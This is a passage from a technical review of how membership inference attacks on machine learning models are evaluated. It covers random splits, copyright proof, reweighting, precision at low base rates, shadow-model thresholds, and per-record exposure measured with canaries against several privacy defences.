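Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models for which random splits exist. The Pile has an official test set, and researchers have trained the Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B language models on the rest. For the newer DataComp and DataComp-LM projects, researchers drew random subsets from pools of 12.8 billion captioned images and 240 trillion tokens of text, then trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on them. They usually filtered the subset before training, so an evaluator has to apply the same filter to the non-members.

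Meeus and colleagues also suggest planting random sequences in the training data, or fine-tuning an existing model on a random half of a small dataset. Fine-tuning takes much less compute, but a model's memorization of a small dataset it was trained on last is probably a poor guide to its memorization of web pages from pretraining.

A single training run is enough to evaluate an attack if the split between members and non-members is random. In a simulation with linear regression, Even and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.561 from 400 separately trained models, half of them trained with the tested record and half without it. They got the same AUC from one model with many members and non-members. When they replaced the non-members with records from a shifted distribution, the AUC rose to 0.669, although the model leaked no more than before.

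### Can membership inference prove that a developer used a work?

Results on models with random splits don't settle what an attack can establish about a commercial model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, consider an author or publisher who wants to convince a judge that a developer trained a model on their work. They argue that membership inference can't provide this proof:

1. The accusation is convincing only if the attack would rarely accuse a developer who had not used the work. The owner therefore has to show that the FPR is low.
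2. The relevant FPR is the probability that the attack would flag this work if the developer had trained the model without it and changed nothing else.
3. Measuring that probability requires models trained without the work, or a sound substitute for them.
4. Outsiders don't know the training data or the training procedure of a deployed commercial model, and couldn't afford to retrain it if they did.
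5. The owner therefore can't put a limit on the FPR.

The argument depends mostly on whether a sound substitute exists, and Zhang and colleagues consider three. The most common is to measure the FPR on texts published after the cutoff date, which differ from the disputed work in the ways described above. The measured FPR could be wrong even without these differences. Suppose that half of the models not trained on the work have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while the loss on every other non-member is always 1. An attack that labels a text a member when its loss is below 0.5 has an FPR of 50% for this work, but a measured FPR of zero on the other texts.

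An evaluator can also compare works published just before the cutoff date with works published just after it. This reduces the differences between members and non-members but covers only a narrow range of works, and the official cutoff may be inexact. For example, the developer may have copied a website a year before the cutoff, so none of the supposed members from that site would be in the training data.

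The remaining substitute is to compare the published work with its unpublished drafts. Drafts tend to be less polished, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan pages, but not on the novels, would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne". The comparison would wrongly suggest that the novels were in its training data.

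#### What would count as proof

Their main remedy is to add randomness before publication. A newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each web page, then later rank the model's loss on that number among its losses on all possible numbers, or on a large random sample of them. If the developer didn't use the page, the real number is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it is among the k lowest of n is at most k/n. A rank in the lowest 1,000 of a billion would happen by luck once in a million cases. The calculation works for any model, however it was trained, as long as the number was random and didn't influence the rest of the training data.

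A watermark works similarly. The owner uses a secret random key to slightly favour certain words in the published text, and later checks whether the model favours them too.

Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction, in which the owner gets the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage. They estimate the FPR as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, assuming the continuations are about equally likely beforehand. Nobody can count the continuations exactly, but for a few sentences of ordinary prose the number is enormous.

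These remedies also have limits. Random numbers and watermarks can't help with works that are already online, and a developer's cleaning tools may remove hidden text. Extraction probably has the same problem as the Harry Potter example, because a model can learn a famous passage from other sites that quote it. The owner would then have shown that the developer trained on copies of the passage, not that it trained on the book.

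The case against membership inference is also narrower than its conclusion may sound. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference for comparing defences and for auditing, where the evaluator controls the training data, and for filtering candidates in extraction attacks, where someone checks the results afterwards. Their test with random numbers averages the FPR over the random choice of number, and doesn't measure it for one fixed record by retraining either. They accept that the attack will be wrong if the model treats the chosen number oddly. Outsiders, then, mainly lack a comparison group chosen at random. A developer could provide one by setting aside a random sample of its collected data before training and giving an auditor access. This would give a valid estimate of the FPR for a typical record, though not for a particular disputed one.

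### Reweighting the non-members

Even and colleagues try to correct for the difference between members and non-members instead of avoiding it. They treat inclusion in the training set like a medical treatment in a study without random assignment, with the membership score as the outcome. If doctors give a drug mostly to younger patients, for example, researchers have to adjust for age to estimate its effect.

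The evaluator trains a classifier on the records alone to estimate π, the probability that a record with given features is a member. The evaluator then weights each non-member by π / (1 − π), so non-members that resemble members count for more.

In one of their experiments, 90% of the members are clean CIFAR-10 images and 10% are images with added noise, and the shares are reversed among the non-members. With 1,000 images in each group, π is 0.9 for a clean image and 0.1 for a noisy one. The 100 clean non-members therefore get a weight of 9 each and the 900 noisy ones a weight of 1/9. After weighting, the non-members count as 900 clean images and 100 noisy ones, the same mix as the members.

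Suppose an attack flags 20% of the clean non-members and 1% of the noisy ones. The raw FPR is (20 + 9) / 1,000, or 2.9%. The reweighted FPR is (20 × 9 + 9 × 1/9) / 1,000, or 18.1%. If its TPR were 27%, the attack would look strong before the correction and weak after it.

In the actual experiment, reweighting lowered the AUC of the loss attack from about 0.72 to 0.63. The AUC was 0.65 with non-members drawn from the same mix as the members. Even and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on half of the titles of the Biden administration's press statements. With titles from the second Trump administration as non-members, the AUC was above 0.95. Reweighting lowered it to about 0.6, close to the AUC with the other half of the Biden titles as non-members.

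#### Where reweighting fails

Weighting non-members to match the members works only if every kind of record found among the members also occurs among the non-members. WikiMIA violates this condition badly, because weighting non-member pages about events in 2023 cannot make them match member pages about events in 2014. When the groups overlap only slightly, a few non-members get very large weights. Even and colleagues limited π to between 0.01 and 0.99 in their language-model experiments, which still allows a single non-member to have a weight of 99.

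Large weights also reduce the effective sample size. In the CIFAR-10 example, the 1,000 weighted non-members give about as much precision as 123 unweighted ones, and a single false positive on a clean image adds 0.9 percentage points to the FPR. An evaluator would need many times more non-members to measure an FPR of 0.1%. Even and colleagues mostly report AUCs, and the lowest FPR in their tables is 20%.

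The correction also requires good estimates of π. In the regression simulation, the correct AUC was 0.561 and the uncorrected AUC was 0.669. Weights based on the true probabilities gave 0.562, but weights learned from the data gave 0.595, which removes only about two thirds of the error. If the classifier misses a relevant difference between members and non-members, the bias from that difference remains after reweighting.

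The correction can also hide real leakage. On the GitHub, arXiv and PubMed Central parts of MIMIR, it removed most of the apparent signal from an attack on Pythia-12b. Even and colleagues take this as a sign of little memorization, which agrees with earlier work. But members and non-members overlap least in these parts, so the result depends on relatively few non-members and is weaker evidence than the same result from a random split.

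Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*, warn that methods that reweight non-members can badly understate leakage when members and non-members are very different. They instead learn how a non-member's membership score depends on its features, then predict the scores that non-members resembling the members would have.

These predictions may be wrong where few real non-members exist, so Yang and colleagues estimate the error and correct for it. They fit the method on the non-members least like the members, test it on non-members with known scores that are more like the members, and record how much it overstates leakage. They repeat this for several distances, extrapolate the error to the actual distance between members and non-members, and subtract it from the final estimate. Their results were more stable than those of the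 methods they compared it with, but the correction assumes that the error keeps growing in the same way beyond the distances they could test.

Neither method resolves Zhang and colleagues' objection. Both need a set of records that are known to be members, which the author in a copyright dispute lacks. They also estimate leakage over a population of records, so they can't give the FPR for a particular book. They are better suited to an auditor who knows part of the training data but can't retrain the model.

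### Filtering by the model's own answers

Some evaluators deliberately make members and non-members differ. In *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, Xu and Tan (2023) studied attackers who see only the model's predicted label. These attackers measure how much they must alter an image before the label changes, since members tend to withstand larger changes. If the model already misclassifies the image, they set this distance to zero, which in effect labels it a non-member.

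Xu and Tan argue that this shortcut, rather than the measured distances, accounts for much of the reported success. They therefore propose a "cbalanced" set, with equal numbers of members and non-members, all correctly classified by the target model. On this set, an attacker who relies only on misclassification does no better than guessing.

Their results allow a simple check. Suppose the model classifies all its training images correctly and gets a share g of the non-members wrong. Each misclassified non-member scores below every member, so

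AUC on the ordinary set = g + (1 − g) × AUC on the filtered set.

The table uses the gap between training and test accuracy for g.

| Dataset and training images | g | AUC, filtered set | AUC predicted for ordinary set | AUC measured on ordinary set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 0.18 | 0.629 | 0.696 | 0.698 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.671 | 0.750 | 0.753 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 0.28 | 0.727 | 0.803 | 0.822 |
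| CIFAR-100, 50,000 | 0.34 | 0.672 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| CIFAR-100, 40,000 | 0.39 | 0.693 | 0.813 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-100, 30,000 | 0.42 | 0.719 | 0.837 | 0.832 |

The formula fits closely, so misclassified non-members do explain nearly all of the difference between the two sets.

The filter makes the groups less alike, however, because it depends on the trained model. It removes the hardest non-members but almost no members, since the model has learned to classify even its hard training images correctly. The filtered set therefore compares both easy and hard members with only the easier non-members. A real attacker would also use misclassification, so the AUC on the filtered set does not estimate the privacy risk. Xu and Tan present the filter as a way to study the attack's own contribution and say they are not criticizing ordinary balanced sets.

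At low FPRs, the filter should matter much less. A misclassified image has a distance of zero, so it is never a false positive at a strict threshold. Removing these images, which make up 28% of the non-members, leaves the number of false positives unchanged, so an FPR of 0.1% on the filtered set corresponds to 0.072% on the ordinary one. But for the CIFAR-10 model with 5,000 training images, Xu and Tan report a TPR at 0.1% FPR of 1.6% on the ordinary set and 0% on the filtered one. This drop is probably mostly due to chance, because each set had only about 500 non-members among its 1,000 images, too few to measure an FPR of 0.1%.

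## Precision when members are rare, and how the threshold is chosen

Testing an attack on equal numbers of members and non-members gives each candidate a 50% prior chance of being a member. Members are usually rarer in real attacks. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on patients whom a hospital admitted during an epidemic. The attacker's candidates are the patients and everyone else in the city or district, so nearly all are non-members. An FPR that looks negligible in a balanced test can then produce more false positives than true positives.

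The base rate depends on the attacker's candidates and what else the attacker knows, not on the model. A hospital employee who holds 2,000 records and knows that the hospital used half of them for training has a base rate of 50%. A stranger testing everyone in the city might have one far below 1%. Someone who knows that a neighbour spent a week in that hospital has a base rate somewhere in between.

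### One attack at four base rates

The first section gave the formula for precision, where p is the base rate:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

LiRA found 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%. With a base rate of 10%, correctly accused members make up 0.1 × 8.4% = 0.84% of all candidates, and wrongly accused non-members make up 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.09%. Precision is 0.84 / 0.93, or 90%. The table repeats the calculation for a million candidates. The last column uses LiRA's TPR of 2.2% at an FPR of 0.001%. This TPR is less certain because it depends on very few false positives.

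| Base rate | Members found | Non-members wrongly accused | Precision at 0.1% FPR | Precision at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42,000 | 500 | 98.8% | 99.95% |
| 10% | 8,400 | 900 | 90.3% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 840 | 990 | 45.9% | 95.7% |
| 0.1% | 84 | 999 | 7.8% | 68.8% |

The same calculation is simpler in odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by TPR / FPR, which is 84 here. To be 95% sure that a flagged person is a member, an attacker needs a ratio of 19 at a base rate of 50%, 171 at 10%, and 1,881 at 1%. At a base rate of 1%, even an attacker who finds every member therefore needs an FPR of about 0.05% or lower.

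### Whether to report precision

Jayaraman and colleagues proposed reporting precision alongside advantage (the TPR minus the FPR). Their example is a model trained with a weak differential privacy guarantee, ε = 5. Under that guarantee, an attacker could still find 99% of members at an FPR of 1%, an advantage of 98 percentage points. But if there are 100 non-members for every member, about half of the records the attacker flags as members are non-members.

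They also measured the effect on neural networks trained on 10,000 records. The table gives the highest precision of four attacks, with equal numbers of members and non-members and with ten non-members per member (a base rate of 9%).

| Attack | Shopping records, 1:1 | Shopping records, 10:1 | News articles, 1:1 | News articles, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 73.0% | 21.2% | 57.9% | 12.2% |
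| Shokri and colleagues | 73.4% | 33.1% | 91.7% | 67.3% |
| Noise attack | 93.4% | 69.7% | 98.8% | 74.3% |
| Loss and noise combined | 98.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 93.0% |

The combined attack still seems to work when members are scarce, and they conclude that it threatens privacy even then. In the balanced test on shopping records, however, it found only about 0.1% of the members, or roughly ten people. The 97.5% precision is encouraging for the attacker but uncertain, because it is based on so few accusations.

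Carlini and colleagues prefer the TPR and FPR to precision because evaluators often don't know how common members are. Readers can use the TPR and FPR to calculate precision for any base rate, while a published precision holds for only one. But many readers may not do this calculation, and may mistakenly assume that an FPR of 0.1% means one accusation in a thousand is wrong.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues that a low FPR alone does not show that an attack is reliable. It requires an attack to find some members at an FPR near zero and to reach at least 95% precision when 10% of the candidates are members. Of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset reviewed, 16 met both requirements.

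Whether an attack passes can depend on the FPR at which they test it. LiRA passed on CIFAR-10, where they used an FPR of 0.001%, but failed on shopping records, where they used 0.1% and its precision was 82%. At 0.1%, LiRA would have failed on CIFAR-10 too, with the 90% precision in the table above.

They also treat an attack with no false positives as reliable at every base rate, which is too generous. One of the 16 passes is an attack that identified a single hepatitis patient, in a dataset with at most 77 non-members. They acknowledge that such small counts add uncertainty. Stronger results have the same problem. RMIA found 2.13% of CIFAR-10 members with no false positives. If the test had 25,000 non-members, as is usual for that dataset, the true FPR could be as high as 0.012%, and precision at a base rate of 1% could be as low as 64%.

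#### The ROC curve stays the same

The base rate p doesn't change the ROC curve, because the TPR and FPR don't depend on the ratio of members to non-members. The curve stays the same even if the attacker builds p into the score, as Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) do in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*. For independent records, this adds the same term, log(p / (1 − p)), to every candidate's log-odds of membership, so the order of the candidates doesn't change.

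The disagreement is therefore about how to read the curve, and an evaluator can easily help readers by drawing lines of constant precision on the plot. At a given base rate, points with the same precision have the same ratio of TPR to FPR, so on a logarithmic ROC plot they form a straight line parallel to the diagonal for guessing. For 95% precision at a base rate of 10%, the TPR on this line is 171 times the FPR, which puts the line a little more than two powers of ten above the diagonal. Lines for two or three base rates would show where the attack is precise enough for each.

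#### Low precision can still do harm

If 1% of the people tested are members, a positive result from LiRA raises the probability that a person is a member to 46%. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer stress that this person can still plausibly deny being a member, which matters if someone has to prove membership. An insurer or employer may not need proof, and few patients would be comfortable with a 46% probability. In their study of LiRA, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues accept that moderate precision can still give an attacker leads to investigate.

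For this kind of harm, the ratio of TPR to FPR is more useful, because it measures how much a positive result changes the attacker's prior belief. Differential privacy limits this ratio to about e^ε at any base rate, so, apart from sampling error, a ratio of 84 rules out a guarantee with ε below about 4.4.

### Controlling the share of wrong accusations

An attacker with many candidates can calculate roughly the maximum share of accusations that are wrong without knowing the base rate. With a million candidates and an FPR of 0.1%, there should be at most about 1,000 false accusations. If the attacker accuses 42,500 people, no more than about 2% of the accusations are wrong, but if the attacker accuses 1,830, up to 55% may be wrong. The attacker can then tighten the threshold until this maximum is acceptable.

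Statisticians call the expected share of wrong accusations the false discovery rate. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, designed a wrapper for existing attacks that keeps this rate below a chosen level. In the version based on a classifier, it works as follows:

1. The attacker splits some auxiliary data in two and trains surrogate models, which play the role of shadow models, on random subsets of one part.
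2. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the surrogates' outputs on their own training records from their outputs on some of the other records.
3. The attacker uses the classifier to score a reserved set of known non-members.
4. For each candidate, the attacker works out the share of these reference scores that look at least as much like a member's as the candidate's does.
5. The attacker adjusts these shares, because all of them depend on the same reference set, and accuses the candidates whose adjusted share is below the chosen level.

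The attacker needs no membership labels from the target model. But the reference scores come from surrogate models and the candidates' scores from the target, so the guarantee depends on the surrogates and the target scoring non-members similarly. The method also helps little when the attacker has only one person to test, because a single result gives almost no information about the base rate.

### Thresholds from the target and from shadow models

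The precision figures above assume that the attacker can set a threshold that achieves the reported FPR. But most evaluators choose the threshold using the target's own non-members, as in the LiRA protocol, and a real attacker cannot do that.

Jayaraman and colleagues had already described a way to choose the threshold that a real attacker could use. The attacker samples a training set of the same size as the target's from the same population, trains a model on it, and finds the threshold that gives the highest TPR on this model while keeping the FPR within the chosen limit. The attacker then uses that threshold against the target.

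The loss attack's advantage on shopping records rose from 34 to 62 percentage points when the attacker replaced the original threshold, the average training loss, with one chosen on another model to maximize advantage. About 960 of the 10,000 non-members had a loss of exactly zero, so no threshold could give the attack an FPR much below 10%.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues tested how well LiRA thresholds carry over from shadow models to the target. They used each of their 256 models as the target in turn. They found the threshold that gave the intended FPR on each of the other 255 models, then applied the median of these thresholds to the target. They repeated this for the baseline, regularized and pre-trained models described in the section on data splits, where better training greatly lowered LiRA's TPR.

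When they instead took the threshold from the target itself and aimed for an FPR of 0.001%, precision was 100% for every version of LiRA, every kind of training and every base rate. The test design guarantees this result, because 0.001% of 25,000 non-members is less than one, so the threshold must be set where there are no false positives.

The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results with thresholds from shadow models. Each figure is an average over the targets, followed by the standard deviation. "Separate" means that LiRA estimates a standard deviation for each record, and "shared" means that it estimates one for all of them.

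| Training and LiRA version | TPR | FPR reached (aim: 0.001%) | Precision, 1% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 50% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, separate | 3.99% ± 0.16 | 0.002% ± 0.003 | 94.7% ± 6.1 | 99.5% ± 0.7 | 99.9% ± 0.1 |
| Regularized, separate | 0.22% ± 0.48 | 0.033% ± 0.466 | 66.5% ± 34.9 | 90.9% ± 12.2 | 98.4% ± 5.3 |
| Regularized, shared | 0.64% ± 0.10 | 0.002% ± 0.003 | 80.1% ± 21.5 | 96.7% ± 6.5 | 99.5% ± 3.0 |
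| Pre-trained, separate | 0.08% ± 0.05 | 0.017% ± 0.045 | 49.1% ± 44.9 | 70.8% ± 30.4 | 91.5% ± 12.4 |
| Pre-trained, shared | 0.08% ± 0.02 | 0.002% ± 0.003 | 59.3% ± 42.0 | 83.5% ± 18.4 | 97.2% ± 3.4 |
| Pre-trained, offline | 0.03% ± 0.09 | 0.026% ± 0.085 | 32.7% ± 46.5 | 37.3% ± 43.6 | 56.2% ± 36.2 |

They conclude that even an attacker with ample resources cannot set thresholds reliably against well-trained models. Regularization and pre-training bring the outputs for members and non-members closer together, so random differences in training affect the extreme scores more. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) gives a related reason. Scores calibrated with reference models depend heavily on the particular target and reference models, each of which is one random draw from many possible models.

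#### How much of the spread is chance

The CIFAR-10 figures only partly support this conclusion, because 25,000 non-members are too few to calibrate an FPR of 0.001%. Half of the shadow models have no non-member above the median threshold, so a new target of the same kind should have about an even chance of producing no false positives. That corresponds to a true FPR of roughly 0.003%. The 0.002% ± 0.003 in three rows of the table is close to what chance alone would produce.

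Chance also explains much of the spread in precision. For the regularized models with separate standard deviations, a typical TPR is about 0.2%. At a base rate of 1%, a target with no false positives has a precision of 100%, and a single false positive lowers it to about 34%. Averaging over targets with zero, one or several false positives gives about 65%, with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points, which nearly matches the table. Few individual targets therefore have a precision close to the average of 66.5%.

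The standard deviations that exceed their means need a different explanation. In the same row, the FPR is 0.033% with a standard deviation of 0.466%, or 14 times the mean. For 256 non-negative numbers, the largest possible ratio is 16, reached when all but one are zero. One target with an FPR of about 7.5% and 255 targets near 0.003% would produce both figures. The offline attack on the regularized models had an FPR of 0.262% ± 4.138, which suggests that the attacker labeled about two thirds of the non-members as members on a single target. The attack's TPR suggests that it also labeled a similar share of that target's members as members.

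In these cases, the thresholds apparently failed badly on one model and worked about as intended on the others. An attacker who expected to accuse a few people in a thousand but instead accused two thirds would notice the error, so the failure is less dangerous for the attacker than the average suggests. A failure that produced an FPR of 1% would be harder to spot.

The pre-trained models are better evidence of poor transfer. Their FPR was 0.017% ± 0.045 with separate standard deviations. The spread is much less extreme relative to the mean here, so several targets must have been well above the intended rate. Using a shared standard deviation removed the problem. On CIFAR-100, the FPR for the regularized models stayed at 0.002% ± 0.003 with every version of LiRA, so thresholds do not always transfer badly when models are well trained.

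#### The same test at 0.1%

With an intended FPR of 0.1%, the thresholds worked much better, but precision was lower.

| Training and LiRA version | TPR | FPR reached (aim: 0.1%) | Precision, 1% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 50% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, separate | 10.2% ± 0.4 | 0.101% ± 0.022 | 51.2% ± 5.3 | 91.9% ± 1.6 | 99.0% ± 0.2 |
| Regularized, separate | 2.8% ± 0.8 | 0.189% ± 0.871 | 21.6% ± 7.2 | 72.8% ± 11.4 | 95.4% ± 4.9 |
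| Regularized, shared | 3.5% ± 0.4 | 0.103% ± 0.032 | 26.6% ± 5.1 | 79.2% ± 6.1 | 97.0% ± 2.6 |
| Pre-trained, shared | 0.8% ± 0.1 | 0.101% ± 0.025 | 7.9% ± 1.7 | 48.2% ± 5.4 | 89.2% ± 2.0 |

For the baseline, thresholds from the target gave almost the same precision (51.3%, 92.0% and 99.0%). For the regularized models with a shared standard deviation, the target's own threshold gives a TPR that implies a precision of about 80% at a base rate of 10%, compared with 79.2% in the table. At this FPR, the source of the threshold therefore has little effect on precision, except in the row with another very large standard deviation. The low precision comes almost entirely from the base rate and from LiRA's weaker performance against well-trained models.

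#### How much the thresholds vary

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also compared the thresholds, using online LiRA and the regularized CIFAR-10 models. They measured variation as the median distance between a model's threshold and the median threshold, as a percentage of the median threshold.

| Intended FPR | Median threshold, one run | Variation, one run of 256 models | Variation, 12 independent runs |
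|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 4.63 | 26.6% | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.67 | 7.5% | 12.0% |

At an FPR of 0.001%, each model's threshold depends on its highest-scoring non-member. At 0.1%, it depends on roughly the 25th highest, which varies much less from model to model. Lassila and colleagues also found fairly stable thresholds at an intended FPR of 1%. They estimated the thresholds on simulated targets, and the actual FPR was close to 1%.

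An attacker could probably do better at a false-positive rate of 0.001% by pooling the non-member scores from all the shadow models. The 255 models provide about 6.4 million scores, so the threshold would no longer depend on one extreme score per model. But the scores cover only 50,000 different images, so the gain would be smaller than with 6.4 million independent scores.

In all these tests, the shadow models had the same architecture, training recipe and data source as the target, which gives the attacker an advantage. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues note earlier evidence that thresholds from shadow models transfer poorly to other datasets and architectures.

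### When a threshold from the target is appropriate

Taking the threshold from the target is appropriate in an audit. The auditor already has the membership list and wants to know how well the scores separate members from non-members, without modeling the attacker's skill at choosing a threshold. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound from the auditor's perspective. The bound applies only to the attack tested, since a stronger attack might find more members. The method also allows a fair comparison of two attacks, because both thresholds are chosen with the same information.

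A threshold chosen using the target's own labels is not appropriate for a claim about what an outsider could do. On the CIFAR-10 baseline, it would make it seem that an outsider can identify about 1,000 of 25,000 members without a mistake. To support a claim about outsiders, the evaluator has to fix the threshold before looking at the target's labels, then report the TPR and FPR achieved and the precision at stated base rates. The spread across targets also matters, and a median or a list of the worst cases would be more informative than a mean, which one failed model can dominate.

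An auditor who can't train shadow models can at least choose the threshold on one half of the target's non-members and measure the FPR on the other half. This still relies on knowing which records are non-members, but it no longer guarantees a perfect score.

However, requiring thresholds to come from shadow models can be too strict. To control the FPR, an attacker needs only known non-members, which are often easier to get than a membership list. These could be, for example, records created after training or records the attacker has never shared. The quantile regression attack of Bertran and colleagues relies on such records. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer describe an older attack that sets its threshold from the target's outputs on 1,000 random or synthetic points.

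The attacker needs enough known non-members that resemble the candidates. By the rule of at least ten false positives, setting the threshold takes 1,000 non-members for an FPR of 1%, 10,000 for 0.1% and a million for 0.001%. An outsider might manage 1% using only the target model, but at 0.001% almost any outsider would have to rely on shadow models.

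## Average results and the risk to a single record

Carlini and colleagues proposed the TPR at a low FPR because accuracy and AUC average over everyone in a dataset, but the TPR is an average too. LiRA's TPR of 8.4% on CIFAR-10 could mean that the attacker always finds the same 2,100 of the 25,000 members and never finds the others, or that it has an 8.4% chance of finding any given member each time a model is trained. A patient deciding whether to let a hospital use their record would want to know which it is, but can't tell from the published figure.

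### One record at a time

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, measured the exposure of each CIFAR-10 image separately. They used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images. They kept 64 as shadow models and attacked the other 19,936 with LiRA. When the attack applied a single threshold to all images for each target model, as is usual, it found 4% of the members on average at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

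They then gave each image its own threshold, chosen so that the attack flagged that image in at most 0.1% of the models not trained on it. An image's TPR is the share of the models trained on it in which the attack flags it, and the most exposed image had a TPR of 99.9%. The most exposed images tend to be mislabelled, ambiguous (a bird on a car) or unusual for their class (a boat on land).

An attack's average success rate can be close to zero even when one person has no privacy at all. Suppose a "defence" releases a model that outputs 1 if that person's record was in the training set and 0 otherwise. In a test with 25,000 members, the attacker can identify only that person's record, a TPR of 0.004%, and adding more members to the test can make the TPR arbitrarily small.

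Per-record rates take a lot of computation to measure. Each model gives only one test of a particular record, so the number of models trained without the record limits how low an FPR can be measured, just as the number of non-members does in an ordinary test. Under the rule of at least ten false positives, measuring an FPR of 0.1% requires 10,000 models trained without the record, or 20,000 in total if half are trained with it. Carlini and colleagues reported training a CIFAR-10 model in six minutes. At that speed, training all 20,000 one after another would take 83 days.

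Aerni and colleagues therefore suggest an approximation that needs less computation. The evaluator plants a few hundred records designed to be vulnerable, called canaries, and scores the attack only on them. With 500 canaries and 64 models, each canary is a non-member in 32 models, which gives 16,000 tests and allows 16 false positives at a 0.1% false-positive rate. At that rate, randomly chosen images would give about the same true-positive rate as the whole population, 4%. Even the 500 most exposed real images gave only 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the most exposed images. Images with random wrong labels came close to the 99.9% of the single most exposed image.

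The canary result is still an average, but over records that should be about equally exposed. It also relies on the real data containing at least one record as vulnerable as the canaries. The experiment with 20,000 models confirmed this for CIFAR-10, but using mislabeled canaries with a carefully cleaned dataset might overstate the risk.

Canaries also make it possible to train on nearly all the data. In their tests of defences, Aerni and colleagues varied only the 500 test records and kept the other 49,500 images in every training set, so the target models were closer to those a developer would deploy. This meant the shadow models shared almost all of the target's data, which could help the attacker, but Aerni and colleagues found that keeping the other records fixed hardly changed the results.

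### Five defences ranked again

Aerni and colleagues used this method to re-evaluate five defences that come without a formal guarantee:

- HAMP trains the model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence values with random ones that keep the classes in the same order.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a set level.
- SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on their predictions, using for each record only the models that never saw it.
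- DFKD trains the final model only on synthetic images, which a generator produces with the help of a model trained on the private data.
- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network on unlabeled images and adds a simple classifier at the end. They tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

Aerni and colleagues compared these with DP-SGD, the usual algorithm for training with differential privacy, which limits each record's influence on every training step and adds noise. Earlier comparisons had used DP-SGD models with at most 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues added much less noise to get accurate models. This made the formal guarantee meaningless (ε was in the thousands or far higher), so they treated DP-SGD as another defence to test by attack.

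The attacks and canaries were also adapted to the defences. Against HAMP, which scrambles confidence values, the attacker uses only the predicted labels for 18 altered copies of each image. Against self-supervised learning, the attacker checks how similarly the network represents two altered copies of the same image. The canaries were mislabeled images for most defences. For SELENA, each mislabeled image also had a duplicate in the data, and for self-supervised learning the canaries were photographs from ImageNet. The table gives TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%.

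| Method | Test accuracy | Ordinary images, standard LiRA | Canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
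| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |

On ordinary images, DFKD looks like the safest of the five defences, but on canaries it is the second worst, behind RelaxLoss. The high-accuracy DP-SGD model looks no better than RelaxLoss and slightly worse than HAMP on ordinary images, but on canaries it leaks far less than any of the five. An evaluator who followed the standard protocol, including a low FPR, would have wrongly chosen DFKD over DP-SGD.

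The last two columns differ in the records and, in some rows, also in the attack. For HAMP, the adapted attack alone nearly tripled the TPR on ordinary images, so the canaries account for a further factor of about five. For RelaxLoss, SELENA and DFKD, the attack was LiRA in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of records. The figures for self-supervised learning are for an attacker who can see the output of the network's main part, which a deployed model might not reveal.

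The case for DP-SGD is strong up to about 91% accuracy and much weaker beyond that. The most accurate DP-SGD model leaked 63.2% of its canaries, while SELENA was more accurate and leaked 52.7%. But SELENA's figure is misleadingly low because its canaries are exposed only when their duplicates are also in the training set, and Aerni and colleagues designed the experiment so that this happened half the time. When they always included the duplicates, the attack was nearly perfect. These results come from one dataset, and they don't claim that DP-SGD is the best defence everywhere.

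### What pooled scores measure

Most evaluators can't train thousands of models, so they pool the scores of all records and apply one threshold. Jälkö and colleagues prove that the resulting FPR and TPR are the means of the individual records' FPRs and TPRs at that threshold. A single record's rates can differ widely from these means.

In the LiRA example of two invented truck photographs, training on the odd one changes the model's output on it a great deal, while training on the typical one hardly changes the output. Suppose an evaluator tests equal numbers of each kind and aims for a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

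| | Odd photograph | Typical photograph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LiRA threshold for both: FPR | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| One LiRA threshold for both: TPR | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| A separate threshold for each: FPR | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A separate threshold for each: TPR | 43% | 0.2% | 21.5% |

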